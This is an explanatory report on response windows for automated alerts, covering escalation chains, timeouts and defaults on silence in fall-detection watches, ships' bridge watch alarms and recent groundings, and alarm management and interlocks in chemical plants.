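# Response windows for automated alerts: timeouts, escalation to backups and automatic action when nobody responds

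## Alerts, deadlines and what happens when nobody answers

Many automated systems monitor for problems, alert a person when they detect one, and wait for a response. Ships' bridges, hospital wards, nuclear plants and driverless taxis all have them. Designers must decide how long the system waits, whom it alerts next, and what it does if nobody responds. Each industry has its own terms for these choices, so we first need a common vocabulary.

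According to Apple, when an Apple Watch detects a hard fall, it taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and shows a message from which the wearer can call the emergency services or dismiss the message. This is an *alert*, a signal from an automated system that prompts a person to check something or act. If the wearer is moving, the watch waits for a response and does not call automatically. If the wearer lies still for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown, with a sound that grows louder so that somebody nearby may hear it. Unless the wearer taps Cancel, the watch then calls the emergency services, plays them a recorded message with its location, and afterwards texts the wearer's emergency contacts.

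The 30 seconds are a *response window*, or *timeout*, which is the time a system waits for a person before it does something else. What it does if nobody responds in that time is its *default on silence*. For the motionless wearer, the default is a phone call that no person decided to make. Engineers call it *automatic activation* when a system carries out the protective action itself. An *escalation chain* is the ordered list of people or places that the system alerts when earlier ones do not respond, with the delay before each. Here the wearer comes first, then the emergency services, then the contacts.

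Apple warns that high-impact activity can set off the fall detector. A *nuisance alert* is one that is either false or true but needs no action, such as an alert after a hard tennis shot or after a real fall from which the wearer has already got up unhurt. People who receive many nuisance alerts start to answer slowly or not at all. Researchers have measured this effect, called *alert fatigue*, most thoroughly in hospitals.

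A *safe state* is a condition that a system can enter and hold with little risk, such as a stopped car or a shut-down reactor. The watch has no safe state, because an injured person on the floor gets no safer while the watch waits for a response.

### The time condition

A system that relies on a person prevents harm only if

detection time + response time + time for the action to take effect < time available.

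The *time available* runs from the start of the problem until it is too late to prevent the harm. *Detection time* is the part of it before the alert. *Response time* runs from the alert to the person's first effective action.

Suppose a pipe bursts in a cellar, and the water will reach the fuse box in 20 minutes. A sensor on the floor raises an alert after 2 minutes. The owner takes 9 minutes to notice the message, go downstairs and close the valve, and the pipe drains for 1 more minute. The water stops after 2 + 9 + 1 = 12 minutes, 8 minutes before it would have reached the fuse box. If the owner sleeps through the first messages and takes 19 minutes instead of 9, the water stops after 22 minutes, 2 minutes too late to keep the fuse box dry.

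A motor could also close the valve without the owner. Because draining takes a minute, the motor has to close it before minute 19. The alert came at minute 2, so the response window must be shorter than 17 minutes. If the designer sets it at 15, an owner who reaches the valve after 9 minutes leaves a *buffer* of 6 minutes, which is the time left in the window after the person has begun to act. That time is useful if the owner has turned the wrong valve.

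The window (15 minutes) and the time available (20 minutes) are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses "window" for both. Sherry (2025), for instance, defines an "available operational time window" that runs from the condition that triggers the need for a person to the hazardous event. That is close to the time available, which depends on the hazard, whereas a timeout is a setting that somebody chose.

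The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same comparison to review operator actions. Under NRC (2016), a plant that relies on a manual action must show that the time available exceeds the time the action requires, with a margin for uncertainty. One accepted method is to set the margin to the longest time needed to recover from any single plausible operator error. The simulator test is stricter than the cellar example because every crew must finish within the time available, margin included, so a good average is not enough. Where people cannot meet this condition, designers should consider automation, according to the guidance.

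Finding out how much time is available for a response takes separate work. In one analysis that the NRC published, engineers simulated several reactor accidents on a computer to find the latest moment at which an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria. Few makers of household or office software do anything comparable, and others may choose a five-minute timeout only because it is a round number.

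### An acknowledgement is not an action

An *acknowledgement* is a person's signal that they have received an alert. In the cellar example, the owner would tap "OK" on their phone, but the water would keep rising. The NRC guidance treats acknowledging an alarm as one component of the response, timed separately from selecting a procedure, verifying that a valve is open or starting a pump. A system that measures only how fast people acknowledge alerts can report short response times even when nobody fixes the problem.

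In many designs, acknowledging an alert also stops the escalation chain. If the owner taps "OK" on a leak alert and falls asleep again, the system never calls the neighbour. One remedy is a second timer that keeps running after the acknowledgement and stops only when the sensor reads dry.

The experimental watch app in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (2025) first asks "Did you fall?" to check whether the detector was right. If the wearer says yes, it asks "Need help?" to find out whether anybody should come. The app leaves open what to do if the wearer answers the first question and then loses consciousness. A sensible designer would start a new countdown when the app asks the second question.

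Even a person who has received the alert and wants to act may not know what to do. Sherry's example is Air France 447, the airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its airspeed sensors froze intermittently, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. They received streams of error messages and could not work out what was happening. Response time, as used here, includes the time they spent on diagnosis, which a louder alarm would not have shortened.

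### Approval windows and veto windows

With an *approval window*, the system acts only if a person agrees, whereas with a *veto window* it acts unless a person objects. The watch uses both. While the wearer is moving, it calls only if the wearer drags a slider, but once the wearer has been still for a minute, it calls unless somebody taps Cancel.

The standard reference for this distinction is the ten-level scale of automation in Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens's 2000 paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the human. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards. The watch moves from level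 5 to level 6 after its wearer has been still for a minute.

The scale doesn't specify how long the "restricted time" lasts, though a person's control depends heavily on it. Three days to veto a planned deletion gives someone real control, but a two-second window is, for most purposes, equivalent to level 7.

Aviation researchers have compared similar arrangements, which they call management by consent, in which the automation needs the pilot's explicit agreement, and management by exception, in which it can start an action on its own. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found a strong preference for consent, and the pilots most often gave control as their reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time pressure and workload were high or the task was not critical. This shift is reasonable, but it creates a problem for designers because unwanted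 actions are also hardest to catch under time pressure.

People may prefer to be asked before automation acts, but they don't always catch problems when asked. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each scenario, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation implemented it wrongly. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the automation had misapplied the instruction, and were most likely to miss this when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

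An approval window protects against an absent person, but not against one who agrees to whatever appears on the screen. If the person is absent, an approval window blocks the action, while a veto window lets it through. If the person is present but agrees to everything, the action happens under both. This weakens the usual argument that approval windows are the cautious option. Veto windows are also difficult to use, because an objection is hard to justify before anything has gone wrong and may be hard to carry out later.

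### Four defaults on silence

When a window ends with no answer, a system can do one of four things:

- **Do nothing.** The request or the problem stays as it is, as when the task manager Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* describes a bulk deletion that pauses until the user picks an option.
- **Stop.** The system ends the operation it was running and enters a safe state, as an automated car does when it comes to a halt.
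- **Refuse.** The system cancels the proposed action and closes the request; Temporal, which makes software for long-running computer processes, gives an example of an AI agent whose risky actions lapse if a reviewer rejects them or the time runs out.
- **Act.** The system carries out the protective action itself, as the watch does when it calls for help.

If nobody answers, the system can leave the request open or treat it as refused. The files survive in both cases, but someone could return the next morning and approve an open request that is out of date, whereas a lapsed request needs a new decision. Temporal's design permits either option, because the agent can also wait for days or indefinitely.

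Under both of these defaults, a lack of response does little harm when the request is for a deletion, but a lot of harm in the case of the burst pipe, because the water keeps doing damage whether or not the software has closed its request. Stopping the system helps only when its own operation is the source of danger and it can reach a safe state; an aircraft cannot simply halt in the air. The remaining option is for the system to act without a person, and whether it should depends largely on how much harm a mistaken action would do compared with a failure to act.

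### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Mistaken actions would matter little if good detectors seldom raised false alerts. For rare events, though, even a good detector produces mostly false ones.

Suppose a detector makes 10,000 checks, and a real event occurs during one of them. The detector catches 99% of real events and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other checks. On average, it will produce 0.99 true alerts (1 × 0.99) and about 100 false ones (9,999 × 0.01), so about 1 alert in 102 is real. Catching every real event would barely raise that share, to about 1 in 101. To make half the alerts real, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly the rate of the event itself.

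Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argue in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings will precede one, even if the system detects nearly every collision and seldom errs.

The figures in the example are plausible. The review *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes one set of sensor recordings with 270 seconds of falls in more than 2,000,000 seconds of data, or about 1 second in 7,400. When falls are this rare, even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. The detector in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (2020) correctly classified 95.5% of non-falls but still produced more than five false alarms an hour.

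Much better detectors exist, but they only reduce the problem. In *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications*, Harari, Shawen and colleagues (2021) gave phones to 23 people at high risk of falling, including amputees and people with spinal injuries. Over 2,070 days, the software classified 14,904,000 events. It detected 27 of 37 falls and raised about 45 false alarms, or one every 46 days and 3 per million events. Even so, only 37.5% of its alerts were real falls. Healthier wearers fall less often, so the share would probably be lower for them.

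Whether this false alarm rate is tolerable depends on who receives the alerts. One false alarm in 46 days is a small nuisance to a wearer. But a monitoring centre serving 10,000 such wearers would get about 217 false alarms a day alongside 130 real falls, and its staff would soon learn that most alerts are false.

Designers can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed events. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* describes a detector that was retrained on all the everyday movement the researchers had collected. In offline tests, 99% of its detections were correct, but it found only 54% of the falls. The researchers chose a different version for use at home. Four older people who wore the original detector had received 15 to 21 false alarms in each three-hour day, while four others who wore the chosen version received two to four. The groups were very small, and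 even two false alarms in three hours is a lot.

Camera systems also produce many false alerts. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, monitored residents of a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. In 6,272 hours of recordings with 74 falls, 45.3% of the system's alerts were for real falls. The cameras detected 52.7% of the falls, while staff reports contained no false falls but covered only 28.4% of the real ones. A facility that rejected the system because of its false alerts would go back to relying on staff reports, which missed most falls in this study.

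Nuisance calls come from people as well as sensors. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* (2024) covers 4,409 emergency alarms from 216 people in the Czech Republic, most of them triggered by the person pressing a button. Only 16.6% of the alarms needed intervention, and 55.3% were accidental.

A veto window can filter out false alerts before they reach the next person in the chain. In the example of 10,000 checks, suppose that 95 of the 100 people with a false alert tap Cancel, while the one who has really fallen cannot. Six alerts then reach the emergency services and one of them is real, so the chance that an alert is real rises from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 6. However, the person who cannot move waits longer for help. The Apple Watch calls only after about a minute of stillness and then the 30-second countdown.

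## Ships: waking the captain when the watch officer is silent

At night a cargo ship may have a single officer on the bridge while the autopilot steers. If that officer falls asleep, the ship holds its course and speed. Unlike a hard fall, nodding off in a chair gives a sensor nothing to detect, so the bridge navigational watch alarm system requires the officer to show at intervals that they are awake. If they do not, it alerts the captain (the "master" in maritime documents).

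The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set out how the alarm should work in resolution MSC.128(75), *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002). SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires the alarm on commercial ships above 150 gross tonnage (a measure of volume), except certified high-speed craft, according to the Isle of Man Ship Registry's *Bridge Navigation Watch Alarm Systems (BNWAS)* (2018).

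### The chain, stage by stage

After each reset, the system stays dormant for 3 to 12 minutes, and only the captain should be able to change this period. Then a light flashes on the bridge. If the officer does not respond within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge, in a tone meant to alert without startling. After another 15 seconds, a second alarm sounds where the captain or a backup officer is, loud enough to wake someone who is asleep. If nobody has reset the system 90 seconds later, a third alarm calls other crew members who could take over. On larger ships, the installer may lengthen this last delay to up to 3 minutes.

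The table adds up the delays for an officer who falls asleep right after a reset. The distances are for a ship moving at 15 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per minute.

| Stage | Delay after the previous stage | Total, shortest setting | Total, longest setting | Distance covered, longest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing light | 3 to 12 min | 3 min | 12 min | 3.0 nautical miles |
| Alarm on the bridge | 15 s | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s | 3.1 |
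| Alarm to captain or backup | 15 s | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s | 3.1 |
| Alarm to further crew | 90 s | 5 min | 14 min | 3.5 |
| The same, on larger ships | up to 3 min | 6 min 30 s | 15 min 30 s | 3.9 |

Ships that do not carry passengers may sound the second and third alarms together. This removes the last delay but wakes more people whenever an officer is merely slow to press a button.

### Three miles with nobody in charge

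In the worst case, the captain hears nothing for 12.5 minutes, during which the ship travels about 3 nautical miles, or nearly 6 kilometres. If an officer resets the system only when the light flashes, and is equally likely to fall asleep at any moment between flashes, the average delay is 6.5 minutes.

The captain then has to wake up and reach the bridge. If that takes 3 minutes, a ship at 15 knots will have covered 3.9 miles in total before anybody can take the controls. It travels further while the captain works out its position and the ship turns.

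This hardly matters on the open ocean, but ships can have less room in coastal waters. The cargo ship *Kairit*, which nearly ran aground off Denmark in 2024, had about 5 miles between entering a traffic lane and its next turn. It was making only 8 knots, a speed at which a ship travels 1.7 miles in 12.5 minutes. A ship doing 15 knots on the same stretch, with an officer who fell asleep halfway along it, could pass the turn before the captain heard anything. Setting the dormant period to 3 minutes, with the same 3-minute walk, would cut the distance this faster ship covers before the captain arrives from 3.9 miles to 1.6. A captain near land therefore has good reason to choose a short setting, although the standard does not tie the setting to the distance from shore.

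### Why the dormant period is so long

The dormant period makes up 96% of the 12.5 minutes. Removing both 15-second delays would save half a minute, while halving the dormant period would save six minutes.

A shorter period interrupts officers who are awake more often. An officer who waits for the light each time has to respond 5 times an hour at the 12-minute setting and 20 times an hour at the 3-minute setting. Over a seven-hour watch, such as the one *Kairit*'s chief officer was keeping, that makes 35 or 140 prompts, almost all of them nuisance alerts. The IMO lets other bridge equipment reset the timer when the officer uses it, so an officer busy at the radar may seldom see the light.

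This convenience can weaken the check. The IMO calls for equipment that can register the officer's "physical activity and mental alertness". The Isle of Man Ship Registry accepts infrared motion detectors because they register physical activity, but movement is poor evidence of alertness. A sleeping officer shifting in the chair or a colleague walking past might reset the timer.

### Why the reset is one action, made on the bridge

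The reset takes a single action, so it requires almost no effort from an alert officer. The officer must make it from a part of the bridge with a proper view out, so whoever silences the alarm is standing where they could see the danger. Holding the button down does not extend the dormant period, so nobody can defeat the system by wedging the button down.

The same rule applies to the captain, who must go to the bridge to silence the alarm. The owner in the burst-pipe example, by contrast, could tap "OK" on a phone and let the water rise. Acknowledging the alarm on the bridge also starts a new dormant period, after which the system checks again.

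The standard doesn't require the system to count late resets, meaning those made only after the bridge alarm sounds. An officer can therefore wake at the alarm, press the button, doze off and repeat this all night without the captain finding out. A designer could fix this by having the system alert the captain after, say, the third late reset in an hour.

The delays also differ because the captain has to walk to the bridge. The officer of the watch should already be within reach of a button, so 15 seconds is enough. The captain may be asleep several decks below, and the IMO allows the longer third delay on larger ships specifically to give the captain or backup time to reach the bridge. If the third alarm came after 15 seconds, it would wake the rest of the crew before the captain arrived. In general, each delay should be at least as long as the previous person needs to respond, including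 travel time.

### Why the alarm never steers

The chain ends with the third alarm. The standard provides only for lights and sounds, not for turning or stopping the ship. If nobody responds, the system's default is to keep sounding the alarm and do nothing else. The worked calculation later in this report covers how likely it is that nobody in a chain responds.

The IMO gives no reason for this limit, but a plausible one is that the alarm monitors the officer and doesn't detect what is around the ship, so an automatic turn away from rocks could cause a collision with another vessel. Stopping could also be dangerous, since a ship without power drifts, perhaps in the middle of a traffic lane. Automatic slowing would be easier to justify. A ship that slows from 15 knots to 5 takes three times as long to reach the shore, which would give the crew more time to wake up, though the crew of a ship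 behind might not expect it to slow.

### The mode that ships were told not to use

The standard describes three settings: manual on, manual off and automatic. In automatic mode the alarm turns on and off with the autopilot. In 2014 the IMO advised against using this mode because it had concluded that a ship could not use it and still comply with SOLAS. The treaty requires the alarm to operate whenever a ship is under way at sea, but in automatic mode the alarm would switch off as soon as somebody took over the steering by hand. Lloyd's Register, which surveys and certifies ships, passed the advice on to owners.

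The objection is sound, because an officer who is steering by hand can also collapse. But with only the manual settings left, somebody has to remember to switch the alarm on. For older installations, the Isle of Man Ship Registry asks for wiring that keeps the alarm running whenever the ship is under way, if necessary through the engine telegraph (the control used for engine orders). That would satisfy the treaty without anyone having to remember the switch.

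The IMO meant its advice to apply only until the standard was revised, but no revision appears to have followed. The Dutch government's database of shipping rules lists the 2002 IMO resolution as valid, with no end date.

### *NCL Salten*: the key in the captain's pocket

At 5.06 am on 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship *NCL Salten* ran ashore near Trondheim, Norway, metres from a house. It should have turned to starboard towards the port of Orkanger (Skurtveit, *Kaptein og styrmann er tiltalte etter konteinarskipet gjekk på land i Trondheim*, NRK, 2026). None of the 16 people on board was hurt. The second officer said in questioning that he had fallen asleep alone on watch, according to the Norwegian police (Politiet, 2025). Inspectors later confirmed that the watch alarm had been off (*Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded*, The Maritime Executive,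 2025).

The captain had not switched on the alarm when the ship left port, and he took the key with him when he went off watch at midnight, so nobody else could switch it on. He admitted guilt, and in August 2026 a court gave him a 30-day suspended sentence (Levold, 2026, *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtinga*). The court found him inattentive rather than deliberately careless. He said that a problem with the cargo and the ship's draught had occupied him during the handover, and he forgot the alarm (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*). The second officer denied guilt, and his trial was expected in the autumn.

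The Norwegian Maritime Authority thought the alarm might have prevented the grounding. The captain's lawyer argued the accident could have happened anyway because of the ship's speed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. At the reported 16 knots, the ship would cover 3.3 miles in 12.5 minutes, so an alarm on its longest setting could have come too late if the officer dozed off only in the last quarter of an hour or so. But the prosecution says the ship was without active control for longer. If so, the captain would have had time to reach the bridge and turn.

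### *Kairit* and *Atlanta*: one officer asleep, one at a desk

*Kairit* nearly ran aground while every alert was going to the same sleeping officer. Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit found in *MV Kairit* (2025) that the chief officer had sent the lookout on a safety round at about 5.40 and fallen asleep shortly afterwards. From 6.18 the Danish maritime assistance service called the ship by radio and had its company telephone, but the calls did not wake him. The captain came up at about 6.50 only because his own watch was due to begin. He found the phone ringing, the radio alarms sounding and the ship 1.5 miles off course, heading for the Danish coast.

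The watch alarm was off. If it had been on, and the officer had fallen asleep at 5.45, just after a reset, it would have sounded in the captain's cabin before 5.58 even on the longest setting. That was about 50 minutes before the captain arrived. The investigators thought that the officer was probably in deep sleep and very hard to wake, so a louder alarm on the bridge might not have woken him, but an alarm in another room would have reached somebody else.

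Earlier groundings support this. *Grounding and stranding of the Maltese-registered general cargo, ATLANTA* (2024), the same unit's report on another ship, describes the bulk carrier *Flash*, whose electronic chart sounded an off-course alarm on the bridge for more than an hour without waking the officer. A different chart alarm woke him about two minutes before the ship ran aground. On the *Wilson Newport*, a similar alarm sounded for about two hours, until the ship ran aground.

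*Atlanta*'s second officer was awake when the ship hit a Greek island at 8.6 knots at 3.02 on 29 April 2023. At about 2.00 he had put off a planned turn to let another ship pass, then gone back to a computer in the radio room at the rear of the bridge to write his handover report, and lost track of time. If the alarm had been on, he would have had to leave the desk at least four times in that hour to reset it from a lookout position, or it would have woken the captain.

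The alarm is less useful when the officer is at his post but distracted. The officer of the *Priscilla*, which ran aground off Scotland in 2018, sat in a bridge chair watching videos on his phone. The alarm was off, but he answered radio warnings that he was heading for rocks, so he could presumably have pressed the alarm's button too.

### Why the alarm is so often off

The Marine Safety Investigation Unit's *Atlanta* report lists ten earlier groundings. The watch alarm was switched off in five of them and apparently inactive or not working properly in two more, and one ship had none. These figures don't show how often crews across the world's fleet switch the alarm off, or how often it works, because there is usually no grounding to investigate when the alarm wakes a captain in time.

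The reports suggest some reasons. The crew of the *BBC Marmara*, which ran aground off Scotland in 2021, habitually switched the alarm off and believed they had too few people to do the maintenance and also keep a lookout. *Kairit* had eight cabins and a crew of eight, and its chief officer had rested for at most two hours before a seven-hour watch. On ships like these, the alarm is a backup for an officer whose working hours make sleep likely. *Kairit*'s company has since added a third watch officer and started checking the alarm during audits.

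The key is a simpler problem. The IMO restricts the controls to the captain so that a tired officer cannot disable the alarm, but on *NCL Salten* this also kept the officer from enabling it. On *Atlanta* the third officer remembered the key being in the system, the second officer said it was not on the bridge, and the captain could not recall whether he had it. If the switch needed a key only to turn the alarm off, any officer could turn it on, and a tired officer still could not disable it.

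## Chemical plants and nuclear reactors: when a person may be relied on and when the plant must shut itself down

Unlike a ship's watch alarm, which never steers the ship, safety equipment in chemical plants and nuclear reactors acts without a person. It cuts off the heating, opens a vent or shuts the process down. Designers can automate these actions because instruments measure the danger directly, for instance the pressure in a vessel, and because most plants have a safe state. They still have to decide how much of the protection to leave to a person.

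### From normal control to plant stop

Engineers protect a plant with several layers, each of which should work if the one before it fails. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated acetone plant with the usual layers. In normal control, eight controllers adjust valves and heaters once a minute to keep pressures, temperatures and levels near their targets. When a measurement strays too far, one of 22 alarms alerts the operator, who might start a spare pump or reduce the feed. If the measurement crosses a further limit, an *interlock* automatically forces valves, pumps or heaters into a preset state. The last resort is to stop the plant.

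The simulated reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, about three times atmospheric pressure. At 4.00 bar an interlock turns off the heating and opens the vents, but the plant keeps running. At 4.35 bar another interlock also restricts the feed and stops the plant. Both stay in force until somebody resets them, which is possible only once the pressure has fallen some way below the limit. The interlocks use their own measurements, so a faulty gauge in the control system does not affect them. But they still depend on working equipment and cannot, for example, open a jammed vent.

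An interlock acts automatically when the pressure reaches a set limit. The operator's response window runs from the alarm until that point, so its length depends on how fast the pressure rises. A fault that raises the pressure twice as fast halves the window.

### Process safety time

The process industry calls the time available *process safety time*. It runs from the initial failure to the accident that failure would cause if no protective layer acted. The term appears in IEC 61511, the industry's international standard for automatic safety systems. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow, two engineers at the contractor Amec Foster Wheeler, complain that designers too often neglect both this time and the operator's expected response time.

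Suppose a vent jams on a reactor like the simulated one, and the pressure rises from 3.0 bar at 0.05 bar a minute. The alarm sounds at 3.5 bar, the interlock acts at 4.0 bar and the vessel could burst at 5.0 bar. The process safety time is then 2.0 ÷ 0.05 = 40 minutes. The operator has only 10 minutes to respond, between the alarm at minute 10 and the interlock at minute 20.

| Step | Duration | Ends at minute |
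|---|---|---|
| Pressure rises to the alarm limit | 10 min | 10 |
| Operator notices the alarm | 1 min | 11 |
| Operator works out the cause and the remedy | 4 min | 15 |
| Operator turns down the heating | 1 min | 16 |
| Pressure stops rising | 2 min | 18 |
| Interlock would have acted | | 20 |

The operator succeeds with 2 minutes to spare. If the diagnosis takes 8 minutes instead of 4, the operator's action takes effect at minute 22, after the interlock has acted. The vessel is safe, but the plant loses production. If a fault raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, the window shrinks to 5 minutes, and even the faster operator, who needs 8 minutes, is too late.

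The operator gets only 10 minutes, although the vessel would last another 20, because the interlock also needs time to work. If the designer raised the interlock's limit to 4.9 bar, it would act at minute 38, and the 2 minutes the plant needs to react would use up all the remaining time.

The designer could instead lower the alarm limit to 3.3 bar, which would sound the alarm 4 minutes earlier and give operators more time to respond. However, operators of the simulated plant may choose to run the reactor at up to 3.4 bar, so this alarm would sometimes sound when nothing was wrong.

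Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), expects designers to make this sort of comparison. Under HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to complete it before the situation gets worse. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors*, guidance from the British offshore industry, divides the response to high-priority alarms into detection, diagnosis, planning and action. In the example, detection takes one of the eight minutes, while diagnosis and planning together take four.

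### How much credit a person gets

Engineers use *layer of protection analysis* to decide whether a plant is safe enough. They estimate how often a fault will occur and multiply this by each layer's probability of failing to stop it. If the vent jams once in 10 years, the operator fails 1 time in 10 and the interlock fails 1 time in 100, the vessel can be expected to burst about once in 10,000 years. If they don't count the operator as a layer, the estimate is once in 1,000 years.

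Analysts usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm fails 1 time in 10. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets stricter requirements for designers who claim better performance than that. If a safety alarm and its operator reduce the risk by a factor of up to 10, the plant must document, test and maintain the alarm and train people to respond to it. Above a factor of 10, the sensor, the operator and the valve or pump together count as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic interlock. The system must then meet IEC 61511, which allows a person to be part of it.

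The 1 in 10 figure is a convention. In its guidance on the two classes, HSE does not specify what reliability to assign to an operator, and it warns that the methods for estimating it require expertise and are prone to error. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit in their layer of protection studies, while others allow a factor of 100.

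The credit given to an operator's response also depends on the time available. The handbook *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the American Center for Chemical Process Safety, uses a 1 in 10 chance of failure for a simple, well-documented action with 10 minutes to respond. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the IChemE Safety Centre, part of a British-based body of chemical engineers, also gives ten minutes, but as the average time an operator needs to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the measurement start to recover. Many responses therefore take longer, and a ten-minute window would be too short for them. When the window is shorter than the task, the operator fails almost every time, and assuming 9 successes in 10 makes the plant look about ten times safer than it is.

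The alarm must also be independent of whatever caused the problem. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) gives an example from a plant that draws liquid from spherical storage tanks. The accident starts when an operator fails to switch away from a tank that is running low, despite the level gauge. The reviewers did not count the existing low-level alarm as a layer of protection because it was part of the cause. A second alarm, driven by the safety system's own level transmitter, could count because operators would have more than 60 minutes to switch tanks. The reviewers still called it only a "possible" layer, if the operator acted quickly enough, and wanted the response written into a troubleshooting guide.

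In 2005, both protections against overfilling failed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. A tank's level sensor failed, so the high-level alarm that depended on it never sounded. A separate safety switch should have raised another alarm and cut off the incoming fuel, but it also failed. The overflow and fire cost about £1 billion, according to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*. When a stuck sensor causes an overfill, an alarm that relies on the same sensor won't sound, so even an attentive operator gets no warning from it. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) reports that the accident's official investigators recommended a high-integrity system to prevent tanks from overflowing.

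### Milford Haven: five hours and 275 alarms

Plenty of time does not help operators who cannot work out what is wrong. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. One vessel's outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open, and pumps kept filling the vessel with flammable liquid. Once the vessel was full, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries waste gas to be burned and could not handle liquid. An outlet pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited about 110 metres away and exploded, and the last fires went out two days later.

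The explosion came about five hours after the trouble started, 30 times as long as the usual ten-minute criterion. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* attributes the explosion to several failures, including displays that gave no overview of the process and so many alarms that operators responded less effectively. Two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, according to HSE's information sheet *Better Alarm Handling* (2000). If they shared the alarms equally, each operator had a new one about every 5 seconds.

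HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. This is a strong argument for interlocks, because stopping a plant is expensive and an operator who orders a stop must justify it, perhaps before anybody knows what is wrong. An interlock triggered by a high liquid level would not have needed anyone to discover that the valve was shut or decide to stop production.

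### Limits on the number of alarms

The industry now has numerical limits on alarm rates, which the IChemE Safety Centre compiled from the American alarm standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682 and the British guide EEMUA 191. In steady operation, an operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two in that time is poor. During an upset, the target is at most ten in any ten-minute period. A higher rate is an *alarm flood*, which lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods should take up less than 1% of the time.

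At Milford Haven the final rate was 250 alarms per ten minutes, or 125 for each operator, more than 12 times the flood threshold. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of a similar flood at an Esso plant, where operators normally received 300 or 400 alarms a day, more than two every ten minutes, but received 8,500 during one 12-hour shift.

The steady limit follows from the ten minutes an operator needs per alarm. The upset limit of ten alarms in ten minutes makes sense only if most of those alarms have a common cause or can wait, since ten separate problems would take 100 minutes. The recommended mix of priorities is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high, so usually at most one of the ten alarms would be urgent.

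Too many alarms on quiet days are also harmful, because operators stop believing them, as nurses do on hospital wards. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that during an upset, operators may stop using the alarms altogether and look for the cause another way.

### How well do people respond in a flood?

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested how alarm floods affect performance. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed data from 87 of them. The first group had no special support. The second had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms. The third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI system that detected the fault early and suggested how to recover.

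Every participant faced three faults. In the simplest, automatic pressure control failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. The hardest was a cooling failure with an alarm flood, in which the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague in the plant could repair the cooling system. The table gives the chances of success, estimated with a statistical model.

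| Fault | No support | Filtered alarms | On-screen procedures added | AI advice added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Nitrogen supply | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Cooling, with alarm flood | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |

The usual assumption of 1 failure in 10, or 90% success, was too pessimistic for the simple fault, about right for the second fault if people had support, and far too optimistic for the alarm flood. Experienced operators would presumably do better than students, so a safety analysis should not use these percentages directly. But they are a reason to doubt any single figure that is applied to both quiet conditions and alarm floods.

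The ranking of the support systems is less certain. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, and a second statistical model estimated success rates in the flood of 31% to 45%, with the AI group first instead of third. The AI advice clearly made people faster at the two easier faults. In the flood, the only significant difference between the last two groups was that people with AI advice acknowledged more alarms.

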